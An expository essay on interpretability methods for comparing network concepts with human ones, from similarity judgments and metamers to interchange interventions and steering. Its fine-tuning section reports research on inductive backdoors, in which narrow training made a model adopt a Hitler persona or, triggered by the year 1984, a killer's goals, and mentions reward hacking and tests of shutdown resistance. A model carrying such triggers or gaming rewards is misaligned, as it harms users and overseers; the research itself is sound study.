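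Random guessing would predict a third of the choices correctly. The limits in the second row are below 100 per cent because answers vary when the same question is repeated. Du and colleagues measured this variation in the models by repeating each of 1,000 questions at least 14 times. Predictions stopped improving at around 60 dimensions, and the researchers kept 66 to match an earlier embedding of human judgments, so 66 is not a count of the models' concepts.

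Of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 31 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension, compared with 42 of Gemini's. The mismatches are more informative than these totals, and testing only whether the models could sort objects into 18 categories would not have revealed them. The models had separate dimensions for foods that people tend to group together, such as vegetables and frozen treats. ChatGPT also separated livestock from wild animals. Gemini had one dimension for insects, whereas people had one for animals and another for disgusting things. People also had dimensions for white, red and black, which the models lacked.

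Some of the differences may arise because the language model was given descriptions instead of pictures. A description of a fire engine may not mention that it is red, and Du and colleagues found that more detailed descriptions brought a language model's choices closer to people's. Gemini's lack of colour dimensions is better evidence of a real difference, since it was given the photographs. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also found that representations derived from language models diverged from people's judgments on visual dimensions.

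The human embedding also has limits. It used one picture per object, as *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* points out, so the apple pictured might have been red when other apples are green. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the 66 human dimensions, one of which is "wood-related or brown". If nearly all the wooden objects in the photographs were brown, we couldn't tell from people's choices which property they were using.

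Du and colleagues then used brain scans of four people looking at photographs of natural scenes to check whether scenes that were close together in an embedding also produced similar patterns of brain activity. On one measure, ChatGPT's embedding matched the brain activity about 60 per cent as well as the human embedding did, and Gemini's about 85 per cent as well. But neither model had judged these scenes. The researchers instead estimated each scene's position in the embeddings from the features of another network, CLIP, so some of the agreement with the brain may come from CLIP.

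### Judgments that change with the task or the wording

An embedding built from a model's answers may reflect the task as much as the model. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three ways of measuring similarity: listing an object's features, judging sets of three, and rating pairs. People's answers implied much the same structure in all three tasks, but the structure implied by the language models' answers varied with the task. A study that used only sets of three would have missed this inconsistency, because GPT-3's embedding from that task accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in distances estimated from people's judgments of such sets, and 82 per cent of the variance in distances estimated from the features people listed.

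That model is now several generations old, but the choice of task still matters. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17.5 million responses from eight models, using a vocabulary of 5,000 words. In one task the models chose which words were similar, and in the other they listed words they associated with a given word. The similarity choices matched the models' activations substantially better than the associations did.

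The wording of a question also affects a model's judgments. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), models judged stories by answering questions built around pairs of evaluative terms. The median correlation between judgments was 0.82 when the pair changed but the model and language stayed the same, and 0.72 when the model changed but the pair stayed the same. A researcher who used only one wording could therefore easily mistake an effect of the wording for a difference between models. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) suggests checks such as asking both which of two things is larger and which is smaller. A model that compares sizes consistently should name a different thing each time.

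A researcher can also test a model's similarity judgments by having it compare a document with itself. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) did this with a prompt that made a model break two documents into simple statements before scoring their similarity. Identical documents should all have received a perfect score, but their average was 58. One sentence about a ship scored 33 against itself because the model recorded the subject as "the half-built sloop" on one pass and as "Stork", the ship's name, on the other. Breaking the documents into statements was meant to make the comparison more exact, but it added noise larger than the differences it was supposed to measure.

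These problems make it harder to explain why some models give more human-like judgments than others. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) collected 35,000 judgments about 128 objects from each of 77 models. Further training to follow instructions was among the strongest predictors of agreement with people, while the number of weights had little influence. Such training might change a model's concepts, or it might just make the model answer the question it was asked. Studdiford and colleagues fitted an embedding to each model's judgments and tested it on judgments they had held back. This test should expose random answers, but not a consistent misreading of the question, such as always choosing the word that appears most often near "dumbbell" in text instead of the most similar object.

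### Pictures optimized for a category

Similarity judgments cover only the objects a researcher supplies. If every dumbbell in the collection is lying on a bare floor, no number of judgments will show that a network associates dumbbells with arms. The Google team found the association by using the network to generate the pictures.

Mordvintsev and colleagues started with random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the network's score for a label. If s(x) is the score for "dumbbell" given the picture x, each step replaces x with x + η ∂s/∂x, where η is a small number. This worked badly on its own, so they added a constraint that made the picture's statistics resemble those of natural images, for example by keeping neighbouring pixels correlated.

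That constraint explains why the results look like pictures instead of static, but it doesn't explain the arms, since correlated pixels could just as well show legs, tables or an empty floor. The arms most likely appeared because arm-like pixels raised the dumbbell score. An accuracy test on photographs of people lifting weights couldn't have revealed this.

The picture doesn't show that the network needs the arm to recognize a dumbbell. Suppose a network adds three points to its dumbbell score for a bar with a weight at each end and one point for an arm. Optimization includes anything that raises the score, however little, so the highest-scoring picture contains both, even if three points are plenty for the network to label a bare dumbbell correctly. To find out whether the arm is necessary, the researcher would still have to remove it from real photographs.

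In another version of the experiment, Mordvintsev and colleagues chose a layer instead of a label. They gave the network a photograph and amplified whatever that layer already detected in it. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments. Higher layers of a network trained mostly on animals turned clouds into birds and fish-like dogs, and in other pictures horizons filled with towers and pagodas. The results depended on the photograph as well as the network, but the researchers didn't have to guess in advance which concepts the network had learned.

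### Inputs that a network treats as the same

One can also look for very different inputs that a network treats as equivalent. In human colour vision, for example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light, because both produce the same response in the eye. Such pairs are called metamers, and they reveal which differences a system ignores.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that recognise images or speech. This does require access to activations. If A(x) is the list of activations that a natural picture x produces at some stage of the network, they started from noise and adjusted a second picture x′ to minimise

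‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ / ‖A(x)‖

If two pictures produce matching activations at one stage of the network, their activations also match at every later stage, because each stage depends only on the one before. The network therefore gives both pictures the same label. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its activations were far closer to the original's than those of two random training examples would be to each other.

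People then sorted the images into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages looked much like the originals, but people recognized fewer of those from later stages. They were close to chance on metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The same pattern appeared in all ten standard image networks tested, in networks trained without category labels, and in two speech networks, for which people had to match each metamer to one of 793 words.

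A network's category can therefore include nearly everything people would include, along with an enormous number of other things. Accuracy tests can't reveal the extra members, because they use only pictures that people have already labelled. Metamers reveal distinctions that people make and the network doesn't, whereas adversarial examples reveal distinctions that only the network makes. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. Among networks trained to resist adversarial examples, the more resistant ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers.

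Other networks also failed to recognise most of the metamers from the last stages of a standard network. Across all the networks, people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network, and that the resulting categories are natural to it but are not natural abstractions. Training on adversarial examples made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, so these peculiarities may not be an inevitable result of learning. Even after this training, people recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural images.

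Feather and colleagues' results also suggest caution in comparing networks with the brain. Five of the image networks ranked between 1st and 59th on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, yet all five produced unrecognisable metamers. Across a larger group of networks, benchmark scores did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were. Du and colleagues' embeddings could likewise match brain activity for ordinary photographs even if the models differ from people in which things they treat as equivalent.

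If a network labels certain patterns of noise as dogs, that may not matter to someone who will only ever show it ordinary photographs, but it should matter a great deal to someone who wants to know when the network will fail. Passing the test is less informative than failing it. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that copied its input would pass perfectly, since its only metamer for a picture would be the picture itself.

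They deliberately left out the kind of constraint the Google team had used, arguing that such constraints hide how far a network's categories diverge from ours. When they tried one that made the metamers smoother, people recognised more of them, though still far fewer than natural pictures. A constraint is useful for producing examples that a person can interpret, such as an arm holding a dumbbell, while leaving it out is useful for showing how much else the network accepts.

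### Walking through a category by repeated choices

Optimized pictures show only the extreme of a category, and making them requires gradients. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2007) describes a method from psychology that can show the whole range of a category using only a person's choices, and a network can make those choices instead.

The researcher starts with any picture x and makes a random change to get x′. She asks which is the better example of a dumbbell, keeps the winner, makes another random change, and repeats this thousands of times. Let p(x) be how typical x is of the category. If the network chooses x′ with probability p(x′) / [p(x) + p(x′)], the walk eventually visits each picture in proportion to its typicality. This works because the traffic between any two pictures balances. Moves from x to x′ occur at a rate proportional to

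p(x) × p(x′) / [p(x) + p(x′)]

and the expression is the same if we swap x and x′. The random changes must also be as likely to turn x into x′ as the reverse.

For the network that adds three points for the weighted bar and one for the arm, we assume that typicality is the exponential of the score. If only the bar and the arm can change, the walk's time is split among their combinations as follows.

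| Picture | Score | Share of visits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell with an arm | 4 | 70 |
| Dumbbell alone | 3 | 26 |
| Arm alone | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

Optimization would have produced only the top row. The walk shows that the arm is common but optional, and that an arm by itself is a poor example of a dumbbell.

With language models, the result depends on the temperature, which controls how random their answers are. Du and colleagues set it to 0.01, which makes a model choose its most probable answer nearly every time. A walk at that setting would reach a picture that no small change improves and stay there, so it would be another form of optimization. A higher temperature keeps the walk moving, but then the apparent width of the category depends on the temperature as well as the concept. Widths are therefore easier to compare between categories than to interpret alone.

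Successive pictures also resemble each other, so 10,000 steps may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent examples. If a network's category has two separate parts, such as gym equipment and dog toys, a walk that makes small changes may never cross from one to the other. Starting several walks in different places helps to expose this problem. *MAME*, a later study of metamers, similarly uses people's responses to guide its search, because nobody can read out a person's activations and calculate a gradient.

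### Generalization after narrow training

A researcher can also fine-tune a network, which means training it further on a small dataset, and then ask it many unrelated questions to see what else changed. If learning one behaviour changes another, the network probably represents them as having something in common.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to give outdated names for species of birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even on subjects that had nothing to do with birds. For instance, it cited the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. Another dataset contained 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and did not identify him by itself. The model trained on them adopted a Hitler persona and gave harmful answers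 on a wide range of subjects.

A network trained on the old bird names could learn to use old names for birds, to use old names for everything, to imitate old books, or to answer as if the year were 1850. The training data fit all of these equally well, so which one the network learns depends on its inductive biases, as it does for a child learning the word "apple".

The telegraph answer fits several explanations, since a model that imitates old books and one that answers as if the year were 1850 might both cite the telegraph. A researcher could distinguish these two by asking for a recipe in plain modern English, or by asking the model to calculate the age of someone born in 1820. Such questions are easier to run than the dumbbell test, because after one round of fine-tuning she can ask the model thousands of them, including some she thinks of only after seeing the first answers. Comparing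 this model with a second one, fine-tuned on current names for the same birds, would show which changes come merely from training on birds.

Betley and colleagues ran an experiment based on the *Terminator* films, in which the same kind of robot is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. They trained a model on benevolent goals that matched the protector's. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film takes place, the model adopted the killer's goals instead. The model had evidently connected the goals to the character, and the character to both films. Experimenters could use this design to trace relations among concepts by training a model on one link and inferring others from its answers.

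How far a behaviour spreads also depends on how the researcher trains the model. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how often fine-tuned models displayed a new persona inside and outside the area of their training. They converted each rate into a position on a bell curve, using the function Φ⁻¹, and found approximately a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

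If a were −1 and b were 1, for example, a model that showed the persona 50 per cent of the time inside its area would show it 16 per cent of the time outside. If the rate inside rose to 84 per cent, the rate outside would rise to 50 per cent. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. Models from the Qwen and Llama families shared this line, which is some evidence that different networks group these behaviours in similar ways.

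However, training only the later layers could make the line less steep. For unsafe behaviour, the models still learned it well within the training domain but showed less of it elsewhere. If the same starting network and data can produce either narrow or broad learning, the amount of spread can't directly measure how closely the network relates two behaviours.

The training context also affects how far a behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) fine-tuned models on prompts that began by assigning them a character, such as "Competitor". Before some of these runs, it trained the model so that, as that character, it responded to ordinary web text the way it would by default. This preparation was unrelated to the target behaviour, but it made the behaviour spread further in all nine conditions. One behaviour was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.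 For the Competitor, a measure of how confined reward hacking was to its training context fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. A behaviour that doesn't spread may therefore show only that the model treats the training context as a special case.

### What a model says and how it represents things

Many of these experiments rely on a language model's answers. In *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, Wentworth (2023) criticizes a common way of interpreting such answers. He imagines a conversation with someone who believes he has shown that a model is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. His evidence is that when a user typed that he needed to shut the model down to adjust its goals, the model replied that it would not resist.

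Wentworth objects that the user has only typed a sentence about shutting the model down, and the model has only produced a sentence in reply. Treating that reply as the system's response to a real shutdown attempt, such as pressing a button or stopping a program, confuses a symbol with its referent, the thing it stands for. He would accept a different experiment, using a system that carries out plans written by a language model. A researcher would insert the words "the user is trying to shut me down" where the system normally records its observations. If the system then planned to allow the shutdown and carried out the plan, that would be evidence of corrigibility in that system, though not necessarily in others that use the same model.

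The objection also applies to concepts. A model that accepts images might define a dumbbell as a short bar with a weight at each end, but still rely on the presence of an arm when it labels photographs. The definition is evidence of what the model has learned to write about dumbbells. A researcher who took it as a description of the model's visual concept would be making the mistake Wentworth describes.

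A reviewer of the essay replied that people rely on such evidence all the time. Someone who writes "Met John. Chemist." in a diary has only John's word for it, and that is usually good enough. When a child says "I am a fairy", it makes more sense to write that the child claims to be one. How much evidence symbols provide about their referents depends on how reliably the two go together. For a network, an experimenter has to measure that reliability instead of assuming it. The reviewer also asked two Claude models to predict the result of an experiment on an unnamed model, which was one of the two. Only one prediction was right.

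Odd-one-out studies avoid the simplest form of the mistake. Du and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices but fitted the embeddings only to the choices, so the embeddings don't depend on whether the explanations were true. A subtler version of the objection still applies, because a language model is trained on a lot of text about how people compare things and might reproduce people's choices without using the same similarities in other tasks.

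Comparing the choices with activations provides a partial answer. Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the similarities in Llama 3.1's choices and those in its activations, but only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images. The lower figure is hard to interpret because they took Qwen's activations from the part that processes images, before the rest of the model had computed an answer. Schiekiera and colleagues offer stronger evidence. They found that a model's similarity choices helped to predict its activations for held-out words, even after controlling for standard word statistics and for what other models had in common. Choices that contained only general knowledge about how people compare words should not have improved the prediction, so the choices do contain information about the particular model's internals. However, a correlation can't show that the model uses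 those similarities for anything else.

The objection barely applies to optimized pictures and metamers, because nobody asks the network to describe anything. An arm appears in an optimized picture because arm-like pixels raise the score that the network uses to label photographs. The objection applies more to a walk through a category if the researcher asks a language model which picture is the better example of a dumbbell, since the answers may reflect descriptions of good examples in its training text. The researcher could instead use the probability that the model assigns to the word "dumbbell" when it captions each picture.

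Fine-tuning experiments can provide evidence about a network's concepts even if its answers aren't sincere. When the model trained on bird names cites the telegraph as a recent invention, it may be playing a part rather than expressing a belief that it is living in the 19th century. In either case, training on bird names changed its answer about inventions, which shows something about how the network generalizes.

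Researchers can apply the same reasoning to a single word by measuring how its presence in a prompt changes a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* does this for phrases such as "enthusiastic". It builds a thesaurus in which two phrases count as similar if they change the behaviour in similar ways, then looks for entries that people wouldn't expect, and finds some. A model could define "enthusiastic" perfectly and still have a surprising entry for it.

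## Changing activations and recording what follows

A researcher can experiment on a whole network by adding a word to a prompt and recording how the behaviour changes. If she has access to the activations, she can also intervene partway through the computation. She overwrites some of the numbers the network has just computed, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and records the output. This can show whether the network uses a piece of information or merely contains it, which probes of activations leave open.

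### Information a network contains and information it uses

Suppose an image network has one neuron that is on for heavy objects and another that is on for metal ones. Its dumbbell score is three times the activation of the "heavy" neuron and doesn't depend on the "metal" neuron. A probe can read both properties perfectly. But if every heavy object in the photographs is metal and every metal object is heavy, the two neurons always turn on together, so recordings can't show which one the score depends on.Esperimentally switching off the "metal" neuron leaves the score unchanged, while switching off the "heavy" neuron reduces it to zero.

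A null result is harder to interpret. If the network keeps two copies of "heavy" and uses whichever is larger, switching off just one changes nothing, even though the network relies on the information. A large effect can mislead too, since setting hundreds of activations to zero may disrupt the computation regardless of what they represent. Researchers therefore often replace an activation with a value the network computed for another input.

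### An interchange intervention, step by step

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both on. They compare it with a hypothesized causal model, meaning a set of variables and rules that might describe how the network reaches its answer. In this model, V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the answer is "true" if both are true. The network has two neurons instead:

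H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Its score is H₁ + H₂ − 1.8, and it answers "true" when the score is above zero. It gets all four possible inputs right. To find out whether H₁ plays the role of V₁, a researcher runs an interchange intervention:

1. She picks a base input, such as [0, 1], and a source input, such as [1, 1].
2. She runs the network on the source and notes that H₁ is 0.60.
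3. She runs it on the base, where H₂ is 0.94, but sets H₁ to 0.60. The score is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false".
4. She makes the same swap in the causal model. V₁ is true in the source and V₂ is true in the base, so the model predicts "true".

The prediction is wrong, so H₁ isn't simply V₁. There are 16 ways to pair a base with a source. In the eight where the base's second input is off, the network and the causal model both output "false". The other eight are as follows.

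| Base | Source of H₁ | Predicted answer | Network's score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 0] | False | −0.86 | False |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | False | −1.20 | False |
| [0, 1] | [1, 0] | True | 0.08 | True |
| [0, 1] | [1, 1] | True | −0.26 | False |
| [1, 1] | [0, 0] | False | −0.52 | False |
| [1, 1] | [0, 1] | False | −0.86 | False |
| [1, 1] | [1, 0] | True | 0.42 | True |
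| [1, 1] | [1, 1] | True | 0.08 | True |

The usual summary is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network does what the causal model predicts. Here it is 15 out of 16, or 94 per cent. This is weaker evidence for the causal model than it may seem, because the accuracy would still be 12 out of 16, or 75 per cent, if the swaps had no effect and the network always gave its usual answer for the base.

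The scores are much more informative than the accuracy figure. Whichever base she uses, changing the source from [0, 0] to [0, 1], or from [1, 0] to [1, 1], lowers the score by 0.34. So H₁ also carries some information about the second input, with the opposite sign. The accuracy figure doesn't show this, or even which of the 16 swaps failed. Ranking these methods in a benchmark requires a single number, but someone investigating a network's concepts would do better to keep the table.

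### Distributed alignment search

H₁ failed the test because each neuron mixes the two inputs. The researcher can undo the mixing by treating H₁ and H₂ as coordinates on a plane and rotating them by 20 degrees. The new coordinates, Y₁ and Y₂, equal the two inputs. Swapping Y₁ instead of H₁ gives the predicted answer all 16 times. The network did follow the causal model, but it spread each variable over both neurons.

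Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such a rotation automatically. It leaves the network and the causal model unchanged and adjusts only a rotation R. For activations h, the swap is

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source)

where P₁ keeps the coordinates that represent the variable and P₀ keeps all the others. The network then continues from h′. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network's answers match the causal model's as often as possible.

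One test of distributed alignment search (DAS) used a network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and decides whether the statements "w = x" and "y = z" are both true or both false. The natural causal model computes whether each statement is true, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, the alignment found by DAS matched this model on 100 per cent of swaps, whereas the best alignment with groups of neurons matched it on 73 per cent. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance. These accuracies are for the swaps used to fit the rotation, so they may be somewhat inflated.

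After Geiger and colleagues found a part of the network that seemed to represent "w = x", they tested whether it actually held w and x separately and left the comparison for later. They tried to split it further with another rotation, looking for the identity of the first object. Accuracy was only 50 or 51 per cent, no better than chance, which suggests that the network had kept the relation and discarded the objects.

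The same test gave the opposite result for a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. DAS found a perfect match for a variable that indicates whether one word implies the other, but its representation could be split into the identities of the two words, with a score of 97 to 98 per cent. An experimenter who stopped at the perfect match would have wrongly concluded that the layer represented implication, when it represented the two words themselves.

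The original version of DAS requires the researcher to choose how many coordinates each variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this manual search with a mask learned along with the rotation, but the researcher must still supply the causal model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because it starts with a candidate algorithm, then searches for it in the activations. DAS can therefore find a concept in an unexpected location, but it can't discover concepts that the researcher left out of the causal model.

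### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Networks may encode some concepts in ways that no rotation of the activations can separate, which is a reason to allow more flexible mappings between activations and variables. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm that solves a task will match almost any network that solves it.

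The reason is that the mapping can act as a lookup table. If every input produces a different activation, each activation identifies its input, and so the value each variable in the algorithm should have. After a swap, the table converts the new combination of values into an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The proof assumes that inputs can be listed one by one, that every layer keeps them distinct, and that for each possible answer, every layer has an activation that leads to it. The network also needs enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

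The theorem proves only that a suitable mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and a task in which the model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and predicts the recipient's name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm they tested records the order in which the names appear and uses that order to choose between the names.

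Flexible mappings matched this algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps in models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the equality task, these mappings reached over 80 per cent in a random network. In the trained network they matched well in all three layers, so the equalities had seemed to disappear after the first layer because of using a rotation as the mapping.

These results undermine any claim that rests on a flexible mapping's high accuracy. The mapping itself can produce that accuracy, just as a powerful probe can learn random parts of speech that a network doesn't represent. One check is to test the mapping on examples it hasn't seen in training. When Sutter and colleagues did this with new names, accuracy was low, so the mapping had learned about particular names instead of a general variable. Another check is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network. Geiger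 and colleagues had already found that rotations couldn't beat chance in small random networks, although they could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

Rotations also tracked the language model's progress in training better. In the 410-million-weight model, they came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, while a flexible mapping came close throughout. Sutter and colleagues thought this intuitively supported the idea that networks encode concepts linearly, but said they couldn't make the argument formal. Measuring the mapping's complexity in bits, as Voita and Titov did for probes, would at least show how much complexity is traded for a closer match.

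### Letting the swaps sort the inputs

A researcher can also make the swaps before she has a causal model in mind. In 2023, Alexandre Variengien proposed input swap graphs, which use many interchange interventions to find out what one component of a network represents. For every pair of inputs i and j, the researcher runs the network on i with the component's activation taken from j, and measures how far the output departs from the normal output for i. If the output barely changes, the two inputs are interchangeable for that component, and she links them. Clusters of linked inputs show which differences between inputs barely affect the output through that component.

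In the tiny network, swapping H₁ between [0, 0] and [0, 1], or between [1, 0] and [1, 1], changes the score by 0.34. Every other swap changes it by at least 0.60. If we link inputs whose swaps change the score by less than 0.5, we get two clusters, one for each value of the first input. We don't have to guess beforehand that H₁ might represent the first input. H₁ isn't a pure copy of that input, because swaps within a cluster still change the score by 0.34.

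Variengien used the task of naming the recipient as a test case. Suppose a researcher makes 200 prompts from ten pairs of names in various orders. A component probably represents the recipient's name if its activations are interchangeable whenever that name is the same, or a position if they are interchangeable whenever the recipient appears first, regardless of the name. Other clusters of interchangeable activations might correspond to something she hadn't considered, such as how common the names are.

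Ten inputs can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and a clean set of clusters can distinguish all of them. Like metamers, swap graphs show what a system ignores, but they do so for one component and use ordinary inputs.

The design has limitations. Two hundred prompts require 39,800 runs for each component. If the component plays no part in the task, all the inputs will be interchangeable and the graph won't show what information the component contains. The clusters also depend on the cut-off for a link and the choice of prompts. If the recipient always has the shorter name, for example, the graph can't separate name length from role. The researcher also chooses what counts as a component, so a concept spread across several components may not appear in any one graph.

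### Steering as a probe

A swap uses a value from one particular input. Steering adds the same vector v to the activations for many inputs:

h′ = h + cv

where c sets the strength. People mostly use steering vectors to control models, and then ask only whether the behaviour moved the right way. As a probe, the same procedure can yield much more. A researcher can apply a vector at several strengths to hundreds of prompts and record everything that changes, including behaviours she wasn't trying to alter.

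An early example used a network that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so the network could have learned to seek the cheese, the corner, or some mixture. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, published in 2023, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues found that it pursued different goals in different situations. They identified eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze, and by editing these channels they could partly control where the mouse went.

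They also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse largely ignore the cheese, but adding it had little effect. If the vector represented how strongly the network pursues cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more. Subtracting it may instead remove information about where the cheese is, which would explain why only subtraction worked.

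Later in 2023, Alexander Turner, Lisa Thiergart and colleagues applied the same subtraction to a language model in *Activation Addition*. They subtracted the activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it continued a sentence that began with "I hate you because". The continuation became affectionate. Making the vector took only a pair of prompts and no training. But the vector includes every difference the model represents between the two words, so a researcher would have to compare it with vectors from other pairs, such as "fondness" and "loathing", to find out which difference matters.

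### Why successful steering doesn't identify a direction

Researchers now usually average the difference over many pairs of examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) did this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2, using seven ways of writing the training prompts. The seven prompt styles produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

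Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way, and when the vector cleanly separated positive from negative examples. He attributes the failures to behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. The failures might also mean that the researcher's category isn't one of the model's concepts. If "being agreeable" covers several things that the model treats separately, we shouldn't expect a single vector to control it. In that case, the spread of the individual differences is evidence about the model's ontology.

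In a more extreme example, posted on LessWrong in 2024, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Turner reported more than 800 orthogonal steering vectors (all at right angles to one another) that each made a language model write code. After finding one that worked, they searched for orthogonal vectors that had the same effect on later layers.

At most one of these vectors could lie along a single direction that the model itself uses for "write code". We can work out what the others would need if the later layers really did read just one direction. Let u be that direction, with length 1, so that a vector v changes the amount of code-writing by u·v. Suppose k orthogonal vectors of equal length L all have the same effect as u, which means u·v = 1 for each. The squared cosines between u and a set of orthogonal vectors can't add up to more than 1, so

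k/L² ≤ 1, and therefore L ≥ √k

For 800 vectors, L must be at least 28, so each vector would have to be at least 28 times as long as u and point almost entirely in directions that have nothing to do with code. If the vectors were shorter than this, the later layers must work in a more complicated way. They might respond to several directions, or make the model start writing code as soon as a small push crosses a threshold.

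Steering shows that a change in activations is sufficient to produce a behaviour, such as writing code, but not that the model makes the same change when it writes code without steering. To investigate that, a researcher would record how the activations vary when the unsteered model writes code, remove the variation along one direction, and see whether the model stops writing code. The same caution applies to entries from feature dictionaries when steering is the only evidence for what they mean.

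### Steering along the curve of the week

Adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if the concept lies on a curve. They compared the shape of a model's activations with the shape of its outputs, then used interventions to test whether the two shapes were connected.

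Their main example is the days of the week in Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. They asked it 49 questions of the form "What day is four days after Monday?", covering seven starting days and seven intervals. At each question's last token, they recorded the activations in layer 28 of 32 and the model's probabilities for the seven days, with all other tokens combined into an eighth category.

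To fit a curve to the activations, Wurgaft and colleagues first reduced the activations to 64 components that capture most of the variation. They then averaged all the activations for questions with the same correct answer, which gave one point for each day of the week. The seven points formed a rough circle, with the days in calendar order. The researchers used each point's angle around the circle as its position and drew a smooth closed curve (a cubic spline) through all seven.

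They fitted another curve to the outputs. Here they took the square root of each probability, because the ordinary distance between the resulting points gives a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

Suppose the model gives 90 per cent to the correct day and 5 per cent to each neighbour. Monday's distribution is then 0.76 from Tuesday's, 0.97 from Wednesday's and 1 from Thursday's. If the model gave 100 per cent to the correct day, every distance would be 1 and the distances would not show the order of the days. The circle in the outputs therefore comes from the small probabilities on wrong answers, which an accuracy test does not measure.

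Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring rotation and direction. Identifying one of them provides 8.5 bits of information to someone who considers them all equally likely, but much less to someone who already expected calendar order. The distances contain further information. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between the activations.

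To steer from Monday to Thursday, Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points along the activation curve, replaced the model's activation with each in turn, and recorded the output probabilities. They did the same along a straight line between the two days, and averaged the results for each path over 16 prompts. Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the model also predicted tokens that aren't days along the straight line.

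They measured how unnatural each path was by adding up the distance from each output to the nearest point on the output curve, where the distance between outputs p and q is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). The total was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one. They then ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and had no access to the activation curve, but its result lay much closer to that curve than the straight line did.

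| Task | Correlation with output distances: curve / straight line | Total distance from natural outputs: curve / straight line | Reverse test, R²: search result / straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

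### What the matching shapes add

The forward test is less surprising than it looks, because the curve passes through the average activation for Tuesday, and replacing an activation so near the output with that average should produce "Tuesday". The comparison is also uneven, because curved steering replaced only the 64 components of each prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. This difference could explain some of the unnatural outputs on the straight path, but it hardly explains why probability passes through the days in order on the curved one.

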